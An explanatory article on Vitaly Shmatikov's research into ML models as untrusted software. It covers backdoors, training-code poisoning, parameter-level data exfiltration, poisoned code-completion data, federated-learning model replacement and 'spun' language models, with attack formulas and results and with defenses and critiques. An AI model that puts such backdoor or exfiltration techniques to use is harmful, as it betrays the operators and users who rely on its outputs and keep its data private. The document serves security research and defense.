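# Vitaly Shmatikov on machine-learning models as untrusted software

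## What is the argument, and how does it differ from research on adversarial examples?

Vitaly Shmatikov is a computer science professor at Cornell Tech in New York who studies security and privacy. Since 2017, he and many co-authors have argued that a machine-learning model can pass every accuracy test and still contain functions its owner never asked for. An attacker may have tampered with the training code, the data, or an older model on which the new one was built, and even a model trained honestly can reveal secrets through its outputs. On this view, people should trust a model about as much as they would a program of unknown origin.

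### Training, testing and the pipeline

Most of the early experiments used classifiers, which take an input, say a photograph, and return one label from a fixed list, such as "male" or "female". A classifier's behavior depends on a very large set of numbers, the parameters, which usually start out random. The training code runs the model on correctly labeled examples and computes the loss, a number that measures the model's error. It then works out how a small change to each parameter would change the loss, shifts all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats the process with the next examples. Nobody writes rules for telling faces apart, and training keeps whatever lowers the loss.

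Developers test a finished model on data they held back from training. The share of correct answers is the test accuracy, and whether anyone uses the model often depends on it. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes this check for a customer who outsources training. The customer keeps some labeled examples private, tests the returned model on them, and accepts it if the accuracy reaches a target.

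A model's training pipeline is the code, data, starting model and computing steps that produce it. The supply chain is everything in the pipeline that comes from someone other than the model's operator, and it is usually long. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) describes industrial codebases that mix proprietary code, modules from commercial vendors, and open-source projects that dozens of contributors keep updating. The customer's accuracy test covers only the finished model.

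### What else has the model learned?

Shmatikov presented the argument to a general audience in 2018 in *What Are Machine Learning Models Hiding?*, an essay on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy that credits ten research partners. A two-page workshop paper with the same title, by Shmatikov and Congzheng Song of Cornell, gives the technical version. Song co-authored much of this work.

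Test accuracy measures how well a model does its assigned task, not what else the model may have picked up. Modern networks have millions of high-precision parameters and can reach high accuracy without using all of that capacity. The unused capacity could hold something besides the task, and a test of accuracy would not reveal it.

As evidence of spare capacity, Shmatikov and Song cite an earlier finding that deep networks can memorize randomly labeled data. Random labels follow no pattern, so a network can only get them right by storing them, and a network that can store the labels of a whole data set has a good deal of capacity to spare on an ordinary task. Establishing whether ordinary training puts anything objectionable there requires separate evidence.

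As evidence, Shmatikov and Song trained a gender classifier on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection of photographs, with gender as the only label. The network processes an image in layers, each of which turns the previous layer's output into a new set of numbers, called features. They took the features from four layers and plotted each set in two dimensions, with similar faces close together. At the top layer, the faces formed two groups by gender. In the lower layers, they also separated by race, which did not correlate with the task.

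A map like this is only suggestive. Song and Shmatikov (2019) provided measurements a year later in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*. They trained a second model to guess race from the last-layer features of a gender classifier. On a set of 23,000 faces, the gender classifier was right 90% of the time, and the second model got race right 62% of the time, against 43% for always guessing the most common race. On another set of faces, the same method identified which of 500 people was in the photograph 34% of the time, against 1.4% for guessing. They also trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race. Race could still be predicted from the features of new faces almost as well, at 61 to 62%, so the classifiers had learned to distinguish racial groups even though they had seen only one in training.

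This last result suggests that spare capacity is only part of the explanation. Song and Shmatikov's explanation is that varied training data pushes a network towards general-purpose features, which serve many tasks at once. They write that there may be no set of features that reveals the gender of a face accurately and conceals its race or identity. If so, a smaller network with no spare capacity might leak this information too.

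Shmatikov has kept asking the question in much the same words. He used the essay's title for a talk at the Technion in Israel in April 2019 and again for a conference keynote in December 2020. In the keynote's abstract, he asks whether a model memorizes and leaks its training data, whether it has "accidentally" learned tasks that violate privacy, and whether it contains a hidden backdoor.

### Least privilege, and why it is hard to get

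The essay's remedy is based on least privilege, an old rule of computer security that gives a component only the access or information its job requires. A mail program, for instance, should not be able to read payroll files. Shmatikov's essay applies this rule to machine learning, calling for models that "learn only what they need for their task – and nothing more". This is harder than restricting an ordinary program, because an operating system can list a program's permissions and refuse some of them, but nobody has such a list for a trained network. Shmatikov and Song acknowledged that there was no way to measure what a model had learned from its data. They hoped that methods for removing bias might help, and perhaps differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any one record.

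Within a year Song and Shmatikov had tried the first of these and reported that it failed. The method, censoring, trains the model against a simulated snoop that tries to infer the sensitive attribute from the features, and penalizes the model when the snoop succeeds. On the 23,000 faces, censoring lowered the accuracy of guessing race from 62% to 53% with almost no loss of gender accuracy, but a further step that partly reversed the censoring brought the figure back to 59%. On a model that predicted the age of Twitter users, censoring lowered accuracy on age by 18 points and still left the author's identity nearly as easy to guess as before (34%, down from 38%). Censoring also needs a list of attributes to hide, with examples of each. In a marked retreat from the demand of 2018, Song and Shmatikov concluded that regulators should concentrate on how people use models, since controlling what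 models learn might not be possible.

Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, objected that this evidence was empirical and dealt with one sensitive attribute at a time, whereas least privilege is a demand about every attribute. They gave the demand its first formal statement. Call the input X, the label to be predicted Y, the features that the model computes Z, and any other attribute S. Someone who knows Y can already guess S with some success, and no service that predicts Y can avoid giving away that much. The features satisfy least privilege, at level γ, if for every S

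Pr[right guess of S from Z and Y] / Pr[right guess of S from Y alone] ≤ 2^γ.

At γ = 0, the features reveal nothing beyond the label. At γ = 1, they can at most double an observer's chance of guessing correctly. Usefulness is measured on the same scale, using the factor by which the features improve a guess at Y. Stadler and colleagues proved that features more useful than γ cannot satisfy the bound at γ. So if the features improve a guess at Y by some factor, they also improve a guess at something else by at least that factor.

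The theorem assumes that an input never determines its label with complete certainty. This is reasonable for judgments such as whether a face is smiling, but where the assumption fails, perfect least privilege can be possible. The theorem also doesn't identify which attribute leaks, and it might be one that nobody minds revealing. Still, ensuring that features reveal nothing more than the task requires seems unattainable as a general goal. Backdoors differ because a model can do its task perfectly well without one.

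### Backdoors

The gender classifier learned race features by accident, but spare capacity matters more when someone fills it deliberately. In *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much*, Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov (2017) used malicious training code to make a model store its training data for later extraction. The essay's other example of deliberate misuse is the backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only on inputs with a certain feature, called the trigger.

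The standard illustration comes from Gu and colleagues. A model for a self-driving car reads street signs correctly, except that a stop sign with a particular sticker on it comes out as a speed limit. In symbols, let θ be an honestly trained model and θ∗ the backdoored one. Take an ordinary input x with correct label y, and let x∗ be an input that carries the trigger. Then

θ∗(x) = y, and θ∗(x∗) = y∗,

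where y∗ is the label that the attacker wants. The honest model, shown the stop sign with its sticker, would normally still answer "stop".

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov treat a backdoored model as one model trained for two tasks, the owner's and the attacker's, with the trigger determining which task it performs. Under their definition, the attacker's task can use only the labels the model already has, since the model has no other outputs. Inputs with the trigger must also be rare among ordinary inputs, because the two tasks require different answers on them and the model can give only one. This rarity also lets the backdoor pass the accuracy test. If one test image in a thousand happens to carry the trigger, the backdoor lowers measured accuracy by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

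### How this differs from an adversarial example

In 2017 most security research on deep learning was about adversarial examples rather than untrusted models. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that an unmodified model gets it wrong. Most of these alterations are designed for one image. A universal perturbation is a single alteration that works on almost any image, and an adversarial patch is a version that the attacker can print and stick on objects.

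An adversarial patch and a sticker that triggers a backdoor look the same from outside, because adding either one to a picture makes the model give the wrong answer. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov complain that the literature on backdoors mostly fails to acknowledge this, and they compare the attacks feature by feature. The table gives their main points. It merges two older kinds of backdoor, from poisoned data and from direct tampering with the model, into one column.

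| | Adversarial example for one input | Universal perturbation or patch | Earlier backdoors | Backdoor through poisoned training code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | Usually queries to the model | At least queries to the model | Power to change the data or the model | Power to change the code |
| Does the attack change the model? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Must the attacker alter the input? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Optional |
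| Can one small pattern work on any input? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can it produce complex behavior? | To a limited degree | No | No | Yes |

The second row raises a problem for the argument. The pixel-pattern backdoors of the earlier literature have the same effect as adversarial patches, but the attacker has to modify the model as well as the input, a position Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov concede is "strictly inferior". Someone who can fool a street-sign reader with a printed patch has little reason to break into the pipeline that produced the model. If backdoors did no more than this, the case for distrusting the pipeline would be rather weak, and hardening models against adversarial examples would solve much of the problem.

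So the argument has to rest on what a backdoor can do that a patch cannot, most importantly work on inputs that nobody has altered. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call such backdoors semantic because the trigger is something that already occurs in the world, such as a combination of words or a car in a rare color. In their example, a model that judges whether film reviews are favorable counts any review that mentions the director Ed Wood as positive. Ordinary reviewers trigger the backdoor without knowing it, and the attacker needs no access to the system once it is running. Checking the inputs for tampering doesn't help, because they haven't been altered. For the same reason, certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that small changes to an input won't change the output, doesn't protect against semantic backdoors, though it does protect against backdoors that behave like patches.

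A backdoor can also switch the model to a different task. Code poisoning changes the training software so that the model learns something extra. It produced a model that counts the faces in a photograph but, when one pixel is turned off, reports which of four people is present. Adversarial examples can do something similar, but the one method that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov cite for it has to cover almost 90% of the image. A backdoor trigger can be much smaller because the attacker adds it during training and can choose it for convenience, whereas someone building an adversarial example has to find a feature that the model already associates with the label they want.

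The last column of the table makes code poisoning look more unusual than it is. Whether a backdoor needs an altered input depends much more on the trigger than on how the attacker got in. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov acknowledge that two other papers had used triggers already present in ordinary inputs. One was their own earlier work with Andreas Veit, Yiqing Hua and Deborah Estrin on federated learning, where participants train a model jointly without sharing their data. The other was a poisoning attack by Matthew Jagielski and colleagues from about the same time. If anything, this helps the general argument, because it means attackers can get into the pipeline in more than one way to create the kind of backdoor that no patch can imitate.

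### Neighbors and precedents

Shmatikov has also published research on adversarial examples. The computer-science bibliography dblp lists a 2018 paper with Song on fooling text-recognition software and a 2020 paper with Song and Alexander Rush on adversarial text. *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (2023), written with Tingwei Zhang, Rishi Jha and Eugene Bagdasaryan, attacks models that place images, sounds and text in one common space, so that a photograph of a dog lands near the sound of barking. Without changing the model, an attacker can slightly alter an image or a sound so that it lands next to any chosen target, which misleads any software that relies on that space.

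Others also share Shmatikov's worry about the supply chain. Gu and colleagues at New York University put the phrase "machine learning model supply chain" in their subtitle in August 2017, a month before Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov posted their paper on malicious training code. They built the street-sign backdoor, with a yellow Post-it note as one of the triggers, and it reduced accuracy on clean images by less than 1%. When they retrained the model to read Swedish signs, the trigger still cut its accuracy by 25% on average. They also made the comparison with software, and asked for tools to inspect networks like those programmers use to check and debug code.

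They also gave a reason not to expect defenses against adversarial examples to stop backdoors too. Adversarial inputs, they wrote, are something like bugs in an honestly trained model, and bugs can be fixed. But a backdoor uses a neural network exactly as intended, since the network is meant to recognize properties of an input and treat that input specially. However, they assumed a powerful attacker who runs the whole training process and can set the parameters by hand if necessary. The malicious provider in Song and colleagues' paper only supplies the code and never sees the training.

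## What can malicious training code do to a model trained on clean data?

In the attack that Song and colleagues described in 2017, a data holder, perhaps a hospital with patient records, uses a malicious provider's code to train a model on private data. The training runs on a machine that has no connection to the provider, and afterwards the data holder erases everything except the finished model. Song and colleagues chose these strict conditions because code with internet access could send the data out directly. Under these conditions, the data can leave only inside the model, which the data holder releases only if it does well on the usual accuracy tests.

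Algorithmia, an online marketplace, let developers sell training programs that customers ran on their own data, and it could block those programs from using the internet. Song and colleagues showed that this isolation doesn't protect the data, because the code can write the data into the model.

### Hiding data in the parameters

Suppose first that the data holder publishes the whole model, so the provider can read every parameter, which security researchers call white-box access. In the simplest attack, the malicious code runs after ordinary training has finished. A computer stores each parameter as 32 binary digits, or bits, and a model often works just as well if only the first 10 to 14 are right. The code compresses and encrypts part of the training data, then writes it over the remaining bits. Song and colleagues did this to a 2.6-million-parameter classifier of newsgroup posts, which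 had room for 57 million bits, or 70% of the training documents. They recovered every bit, and accuracy changed by at most about a tenth of a percentage point.

Two other methods act during training, by adding a term to the loss. Extra terms are normal there, since most training code includes a regularizer, a small penalty that discourages needlessly complicated models. The first malicious version is

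C = −λ · |corr(θ, s)|,

where θ is the list of parameters, s is an equally long list of secret numbers, corr is the ordinary correlation coefficient, and λ sets the strength of the effect. The secret numbers might be the brightness of each pixel in some training photographs. Training reduces the loss, and this term gets smaller as the parameters come to rise and fall with the pixels. The provider then converts the parameters into shades of gray and gets an approximate copy of the photographs. The second version penalizes every parameter whose sign disagrees with the corresponding bit of the secret, so that a positive parameter stands for 1 and a negative one for 0. It stores less, but the copies can be nearly perfect.

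### Reading data out through the answers

Many operators keep a model's parameters private and only let outsiders submit inputs, which is called black-box access. Song and colleagues found a way to extract training data even when such a model returns only a label. Their code leaves the training algorithm unchanged and adds made-up examples to the data. Programmers routinely add examples, such as mirror images of photographs, and call this data augmentation. In the attack, the added images are meaningless (for example, all black except for one pixel), and their labels encode the data to be extracted.

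A gender classifier has two labels, so each label it returns can carry one bit. Song and colleagues rounded each pixel of a photograph to one of 16 shades, which takes four bits. To store shade 11, which is 1011 in binary, the malicious code could make four meaningless images and label them female, male, female, female. The network memorizes these labels while still learning to classify real faces. The provider later generates the same four images from a secret key, submits them as ordinary queries, and reads the pixel's shade from the labels returned. At four queries per pixel, a photograph of 50 by 50 pixels takes 10,000 queries.

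The table compares the methods on a gender classifier trained on 57,000 images from FaceScrub, a collection of photographs of 530 people. A version trained without malicious code was 97.44% accurate. Errors are averages per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

| Method | Access needed | What the provider recovered | Accuracy of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting the last bits | Parameters | 9.2 million bits, without error | 97.33% |
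| Correlation | Parameters | 200 photographs, error 15 | 97.27% |
| Signs | Parameters | 25 photographs, error 0.15 | 97.45% |
| Made-up examples | Labels only | 17 photographs, error 11.4 | 96.94% |

A data holder would probably not notice any of these differences. Accuracy fell more on harder tasks. For a model that had to tell the 530 people apart, the made-up examples lowered accuracy by up to 3.7 points.

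The attack extracted only 17 faces from 57,000 images, and it required 170,000 made-up images, three times the number of real ones. Training would have taken several times as long, and the provider would have had to submit 170,000 queries, either of which might make an attentive operator suspicious. Song and colleagues reply that leaking even one example is serious for some data, such as medical images. Chen and Pattabiraman (2024), of the University of British Columbia, later used the same setting to reveal only whether a given record was in the training data. Their malicious code does this reliably for all of the training examples, which could be damaging if, for example, the data came from a cancer clinic.

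The data holder can easily erase anything stored in the last bits of each parameter by replacing those bits with random noise, and the model works as before. The correlation and sign methods leave an odd distribution of parameters, but the data holder would have to know what a normal one looks like to notice. The made-up examples leave no visible mark on the parameters, but a smaller network has less capacity to memorize them. When Song and colleagues shrank one layer of a face classifier, its accuracy on gender hardly changed, but its memory for the made-up labels got much worse. This attack therefore seems to depend on spare capacity, which was only part of the reason gender classifiers learned about race.

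### A backdoor in the loss

To steal data, the provider has to see the finished model or at least query it. Code poisoning, which Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov posted in 2020 and published the following year, requires neither. The attacker changes only the code that computes the loss. They know what the model is for and roughly what the data look like (a white pixel would be a poor trigger for photographs of the Arctic), but they never see the data, the training or the resulting model, which is why Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call the attack blind.

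Training code handles examples in small batches. For each batch, honest code runs the model and computes one loss. Poisoned code does the same, then makes altered copies of the examples. It adds the trigger to each copy, swaps the correct label for the one the attacker wants, and measures the model's error against these false labels. Finally it returns

ℓ = α₀ℓₘ + α₁ℓₘ∗,

where ℓₘ is the loss on the main task, ℓₘ∗ is the loss on the backdoor task, and the weights α₀ and α₁ are at least zero and add up to 1. The rest of the training code is the original. It treats ℓ like any other loss, which teaches the model both tasks. The altered copies exist only in memory, so an operator who inspects the stored data finds nothing wrong with it.

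A small example with invented numbers shows what the operator sees. Suppose that the main-task loss is 0.40, the backdoor loss is 3.00, and the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The code reports

0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 3.00 = 0.92.

Later in training, the main-task loss is 0.30 and the backdoor loss is 0.05. With the same weights, the code reports 0.24 + 0.01 = 0.25. The operator sees only the total, which has fallen from 0.92 to 0.25, as expected in successful training. Code without the backdoor objective might have reported a fall from 0.40 to 0.30, but the operator has no such run for comparison.

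Good values for the weights on the two tasks' losses depend on the data and the model, so the attacker can't easily choose them in advance. The poisoned code instead calculates them during training, using an existing method, the multiple gradient descent algorithm. The algorithm chooses the weights that make the combined gradient (the list of each parameter's effect on the loss) as short as possible, which keeps either task from dominating the other.

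Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested this on a model that reads two-digit numbers, with one backdoor that makes it add the digits and another that makes it multiply them. The algorithm gave 96.0% accuracy on the main task and about 95% on each backdoor. Equal, fixed weights came within about two percentage points on all three tasks, so an attacker could probably succeed without the algorithm on simple problems.

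Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov got their main results by further training existing models with the poisoned code. ImageNet is a standard collection of 1.3 million labeled photographs in 1,000 categories.

| Main task | Trigger and hidden behavior | Main-task accuracy, before and after | Backdoor accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing objects (ImageNet) | Nine-pixel pattern: answer "hen" | 69.1%, 69.1% | 0%, 99% |
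| Recognizing objects (ImageNet) | Single pixel: answer "hen" | 69.1%, 68.9% | 0%, 99% |
| Counting faces | One pixel turned off: identify four people | 87.3%, 86.9% | 4%, 62% |
| Judging film reviews | A chosen name: answer "positive" | 91.4%, 91.3% | 53%, 98% |

The figure in the last row is as high as 53% because a model trained without the malicious code labels many reviews positive whether or not they mention the name. The malicious code created its own training examples by replacing a random part of a review with "Ed Wood" and labeling the result positive. After training, the model also gave positive labels to real reviews that mentioned Wood and called a film terrible.

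The face-counting model is the most worrying of these, but it also requires the most from the attacker. To teach the model that a count of "2", for instance, stands for a particular person, the poisoned code must identify which training photographs show which people. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest that it could read this from the photographs' metadata or run its own face recognizer. The data set also had more than 90 pictures of each of the four people. As tested, the attack would not work on an operator whose photographs don't include the targets.

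### Would anyone notice?

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov acknowledge that people can find the attack by inspecting the code. Their argument depends on few operators doing so and on automated tests missing the attack.

There is strong evidence that existing tests can miss malicious training code. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov looked at fairseq, transformers and fast.ai, then the three most popular code repositories built on PyTorch, a framework for training neural networks. The tests in all three checked only the shape of the loss (whether the code returned numbers in the right arrangement), not its values, so a loss of 0.92 would pass as easily as one of 0.40. They also wrote a poisoned version of transformers, and it passed all of the library's own tests. Better tests are hard to write because results vary with the hardware and with random choices made during training.

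The evidence that this attack would get past human reviewers is weaker. The code passes the tests, but a maintainer who reads each change could well ask why it alters the inputs and computes gradients inside a function meant to measure error. The 2017 attacks would be harder to spot, since a malicious regularizer looks much like an ordinary one. The greater risk is probably in the thousands of modified copies of these repositories. Many are private, and it is unclear whether or how their owners review changes.

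An operator might also notice that training has become slower. Each poisoned batch takes more time and memory because it requires an additional run of the model and two additional gradient calculations. The attacker can reduce this overhead by waiting until the model has almost finished learning, or by altering only a tenth of the batches and half of the examples in each. Even if the attacker does neither, the operator can recognize the slowdown only by knowing how long training should take, which varies widely with the hardware and settings. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that many popular frameworks offer no reliable baseline, but a company that retrains the same model on the same machines every night would have one.

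In their tests, the backdoor defenses available at the time also missed the attack. When the paper appeared at USENIX Security in August 2021, Bagdasaryan advised companies to review and verify open-source code before building it into their systems, in a press release that Innovation Toronto reprinted. Song and colleagues had gone further in 2017, writing that data holders should demand to see the training code and understand what it does. Many of the people who most need this advice can't follow it, because they use other people's code to avoid having to understand it.

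### A signed record of the computation

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov proposed a check that works even if users don't read the code. To calculate gradients during training, the framework records the operations that lead from the input to the loss, and how they connect, in a computational graph. Poisoned code has to run the model again on the altered examples, which adds operations to the graph. An expert could therefore inspect the graph of a clean model once, sign it digitally, and publish it with the code. The user's software would then compare the actual graph with the signed one at every training step, because the attack works even if the code poisons only some batches.

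The proposal assumes that the attacker can change only the code that computes the loss and that nobody has tampered with the signed graph. Even if both hold, an attacker might be able to change the model without adding to the graph, although Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov knew of no efficient way to do so.

The first assumption excludes a lot, including two of the 2017 attacks. One adds made-up training examples, which pass through the same steps as real ones, so the graph would match. The other overwrites the last bits of the parameters after training. Later work on Python, the language used for most machine-learning code, raises a more general difficulty.

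### Attacks through the rest of the software

A Python program usually relies on many packages written by other people, which in turn rely on others. In *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks*, Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2025) counted 305 such dependencies for the transformers library, against 14 for requests, a common package for fetching web pages. All of them share the same memory, and any one can overwrite variables and functions in the others. In the simplest demonstration, an unrelated package changes PyTorch's value of pi to 3. An attacker who controls one minor dependency could presumably replace the loss function in the same way, without editing the repository that contains it.

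The malicious package could defeat the signed graph by overwriting the code that does the comparison, so Gao and colleagues rule out this kind of check. They consider monitoring from a separate program too complicated. Instead, they recommend analyzing the source code of every dependency for attempts to modify other packages, and moving security-critical software to languages with better protection.

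Their own attacks don't involve training. In one, the malicious package replaces the function that runs the model, so that a few pixels with secret values produce whatever answer the attacker wants. The parameters are clean, so inspecting the model file would reveal nothing. The code also avoids the network traffic and unusual system calls that security tools look for.

Gao and colleagues then looked for signs that developers were worried about supply-chain attacks. They used language models to sort through 549,635 bug reports and proposed code changes from the 50 most popular deep-learning projects on GitHub. Only 1.4% of those from PyTorch and 3.1% of those from transformers concerned safeguards against such attacks. The proportions were similar in popular Linux projects, so machine-learning developers are not unusually careless. The count measures what people discuss rather than how well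 they review code, so it supports the premise of the blind attack only indirectly. More specifically, PyTorch rejected two proposals to remove optional dependencies, which the proposer had justified as a way to reduce the risk of supply-chain attacks.

Attackers have already used this route to steal data. In late 2022 someone uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to Python's public package index, under the same name as a genuine component of PyTorch's test releases. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) recounts that the standard installer preferred the public version, which then collected usernames and files from people's home directories. It did not tamper with their models. Gao and colleagues observe that real attacks on machine-learning frameworks had all been traditional ones, aimed at the computer rather than the model.

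Researchers have since extended the 2017 attack to newer systems. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes malicious code that comes with a language model and runs when a company trains the model further on its own documents. The code looks for random-looking strings, since passwords and access keys tend to look random, and trains the model to reveal them character by character in response to a trigger. Gao and colleagues note that Hugging Face, the company behind the transformers library, has a setting that allows code from outside sources to run, and that programmers often leave it on.

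*Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (July 2026) is even closer to the original. Its attack, GradLock, is hidden in what looks like a convenient set of training tools and stores private data in fixed locations among the model's parameters. The data are meant to survive the owner's changes to the model after training, which would fix the main weakness of the simplest 2017 method. Anyone who knows the locations can recover the data from the published parameters alone.

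Two other papers from 2026 describe attacks through software that a reviewer of training code might never open. *One RNG to Rule Them All* considers a compromised library that manipulates the random numbers used in machine learning, which can make a model less accurate, less fair or less private. *(A)iSpy* considers a malicious add-on for the software that runs models, which users install because it promises more speed. Such add-ons are allowed to rearrange the computational graph, so an operator who uses them would find it hard to require the graph to match a signed original exactly.

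Signatures may still be useful for the finished model. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, propose that publishers sign their models with Sigstore, which programmers already use to sign open-source software. This would stop an attacker from swapping a published model for a malicious one. But if poisoned code trained the model, the publisher would be signing a model that already contains the backdoor.

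## What can enter through data, contributed updates and pre-trained models?

Attackers who can't change the training code may still be able to supply some of its inputs. Developers collect data from public websites, combine updates from strangers' phones, and build on models that other people have posted online. Shmatikov and his co-authors have developed attacks through all three, which differ mainly in how much the attacker has to control.

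### Poisoned files in public repositories

Many code editors suggest how to finish the line a programmer is typing. Newer ones use a language model, which assigns a probability to each possible next word. Their developers usually train the model on open-source code from GitHub, and anyone who owns a repository in the training set can add files to that repository. In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) used such files to train models to recommend insecure code.

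Getting a repository into the training set is not very hard. Developers tend to choose the repositories with the most stars, which GitHub users award. About 600 stars put a Python repository in the top 5,000, and several websites claim to sell stars.

Schuster and colleagues picked three baits, each an insecure option for a choice the programmer has to make. The first was ECB, an encryption mode that turns identical blocks of text into identical ciphertext, so patterns show through. The second was SSLv3, an obsolete protocol for secure connections. The third was using far fewer than the recommended 1,000 rounds of scrambling to turn a password into an encryption key, which makes the password easier to guess. Programmers already make all three mistakes, so the suggestions would not look strange.

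For each bait, they added a line containing the insecure choice to 800 ordinary files. The files had to be valid Python but didn't have to be run. They then trained two completion models on 2,800 popular repositories plus the poisoned files. One model was based on GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with over 100 million parameters, and the other on Pythia, a design already used in an extension for Microsoft's Visual Studio. The table shows how often the bait was the model's top suggestion.

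| Model and bait | Before | After data poisoning | After direct tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ECB | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-2, SSLv3 | 2.2% | 90.5% | 93.0% |
| GPT-2, too few rounds | 0.6% | 77.4% | 100% |
| Pythia, ECB | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Pythia, SSLv3 | 0% | 39.5% | 92.7% |

The last column assumes a stronger attacker, who obtains the finished model and trains it further on the poisoned files. Someone who runs the server or distributes the editor plugin could do this. Data poisoning requires no access to the model, and it was also harder to notice because it left the models' general accuracy unchanged, while direct tampering usually lowered it by up to a percentage point.

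The attack can also target one company or developer, whose files often share some text, such as a copyright notice or an author's name. The attacker pairs that text with the bait and adds other files, without the text, that make the secure choice. Schuster and colleagues tested this on individual repositories. When they tampered with GPT-2 directly, ECB became the top suggestion in 73.6% of the targeted files and 0.3% of other files. Poisoning only the data was much less precise, with ECB the top suggestion in 49.5% of targeted files and 22% of others. An attacker who used poisoned data to reach one developer would often give bad advice to many others, and one of them might report it.

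These figures measure what the models suggested, not whether programmers accepted it. The defenses available at the time did badly. Schuster and colleagues tried two methods for finding poisoned files and even gave them the attacker's files as examples. Both would have discarded much of the legitimate code and kept many of the poisoned files. Removing the least active parts of the network and retraining it on trusted code worked better, but it reduced accuracy by up to 2.3 points for GPT-2 and 6.9 for Pythia.

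### One participant in a joint model

Federated learning suits data that people don't want to hand over, such as what they type on their phones. In each round, a server sends the current joint model, G, to a random selection of participants. Each trains it on their own data to get a local model, Lᵢ, and sends back the difference. The server then computes

G_new = G + (η/n) · Σ(Lᵢ − G),

where n is the total number of participants and η sets how far one round can move the model.

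A participant with poisoned data has little effect, since the average dilutes it. But participants control more than their data. They run the training themselves and can send the server any numbers they like. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, used this freedom to replace the joint model outright. The attacker trains a backdoored model, X, and submits (n/η)(X − G) instead of an honest difference. Late in training, the other participants' differences mostly cancel out, which leaves

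G_new ≈ G + (η/n)(n/η)(X − G) = X.

The attacker doesn't need to know n or η, and can find a multiplier that works by raising it each round and checking the result.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested this on a word predictor with 83,293 Reddit users as participants. One backdoor made the model complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". They also made an image classifier label cars with racing stripes as birds. In both cases, a single malicious update brought the backdoor's accuracy to almost 100% without affecting the main task. The backdoor then faded as honest participants continued training, but even a weak one lasted more than 20 rounds.

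The single-update result depends on the server picking the attacker's phone. The server picked 100 of the 83,293 users per round, so a single compromised phone would be picked less than once every 800 rounds on average. An attacker with more phones would be picked more often, and controlling 0.01% of the participants (about eight people) gave an average backdoor accuracy of 50%. Data poisoning alone would need at least 50 times as many participants to do as well, but the paper is inconsistent about the number, giving 400 in its introduction and 2.5% (about 2,000) in its results.

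The server can't easily check for such updates, because federated learning often uses secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the combined update. Without it, the server could look for unusual updates, but the attacker can add a term to the loss that penalizes looking unusual. Taking the median of the updates instead of the average would limit any one participant's influence, but it reduced the accuracy of a word predictor trained without an attacker from 19.3% to 16.2%, since unusual updates are often useful. Differential privacy, which here means capping the size of each update and adding noise, weakened the attack. But the attack still worked for some sentences when the attacker controlled 5% of the participants in a round, and settings strict enough to stop it made the model much worse.

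Later researchers disagree about how practical the attack is. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls model replacement highly effective but less realistic in working systems, and considers it more plausible that several participants would introduce a backdoor gradually. Defenses are still appearing, such as *FedSurrogate* (2026), which proposes replacing the most important layers of a suspicious participant's model with those of a similar, trusted one. This requires the server to see individual models, which secure aggregation prevents.

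### A pre-trained model with a slant

The publisher of a pre-trained model has full control over it until someone downloads it. The downloader usually trains it further, which may erase whatever the publisher put in. In *Spinning Language Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) tested how much survives this training, using a backdoor designed for models that write text.

A spun summary is a plausible summary with a slant that the attacker chose, and the model produces it only when the article mentions a certain name. An article has many acceptable summaries, so the attacker can favor some over others, whereas an image classifier with a backdoor has to give a wrong answer. One test article described the old shale mines of West Lothian in Scotland. The model wrote of strong optimism about the area's future when the spin was positive, and of people's disappointment at the lack of progress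 in mining when it was negative.

The attacker can't easily write thousands of slanted summaries as training examples, so they use a second model, which classifies text as positive or negative, to score the summarizer's output during training. As in code poisoning, the loss is a weighted sum of the errors on both tasks. Two smaller terms keep the summaries accurate when the name appears and their tone normal when it doesn't.

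The classifier reads words, but the summarizer produces a probability for every word in its vocabulary. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore gave the classifier a blend of all the possible words, weighted by those probabilities, so that training can calculate how each parameter affects the tone.

On BBC articles that mentioned the chosen name, the classifier labeled 65.3% of the spun model's summaries positive, against 41.2% for a normal model. Quality fell only from 41.7 to 40.2 on ROUGE, a standard score for how many words a summary shares with one a person wrote. On articles without the name, both figures stayed within a point of the normal model's.

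Neither measure is very convincing. ROUGE doesn't measure whether a summary is true, and the optimistic account of West Lothian scored higher than the normal model's version (37.3 against 32.1). The same classifier was used to train the spun model and to grade its tone, so the model may have learned partly to produce whatever that classifier scores highly. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov left tests with human readers to later work. Readers might well notice some of the spin, since a spun GPT-2 kept inserting "fantastic" into its news stories.

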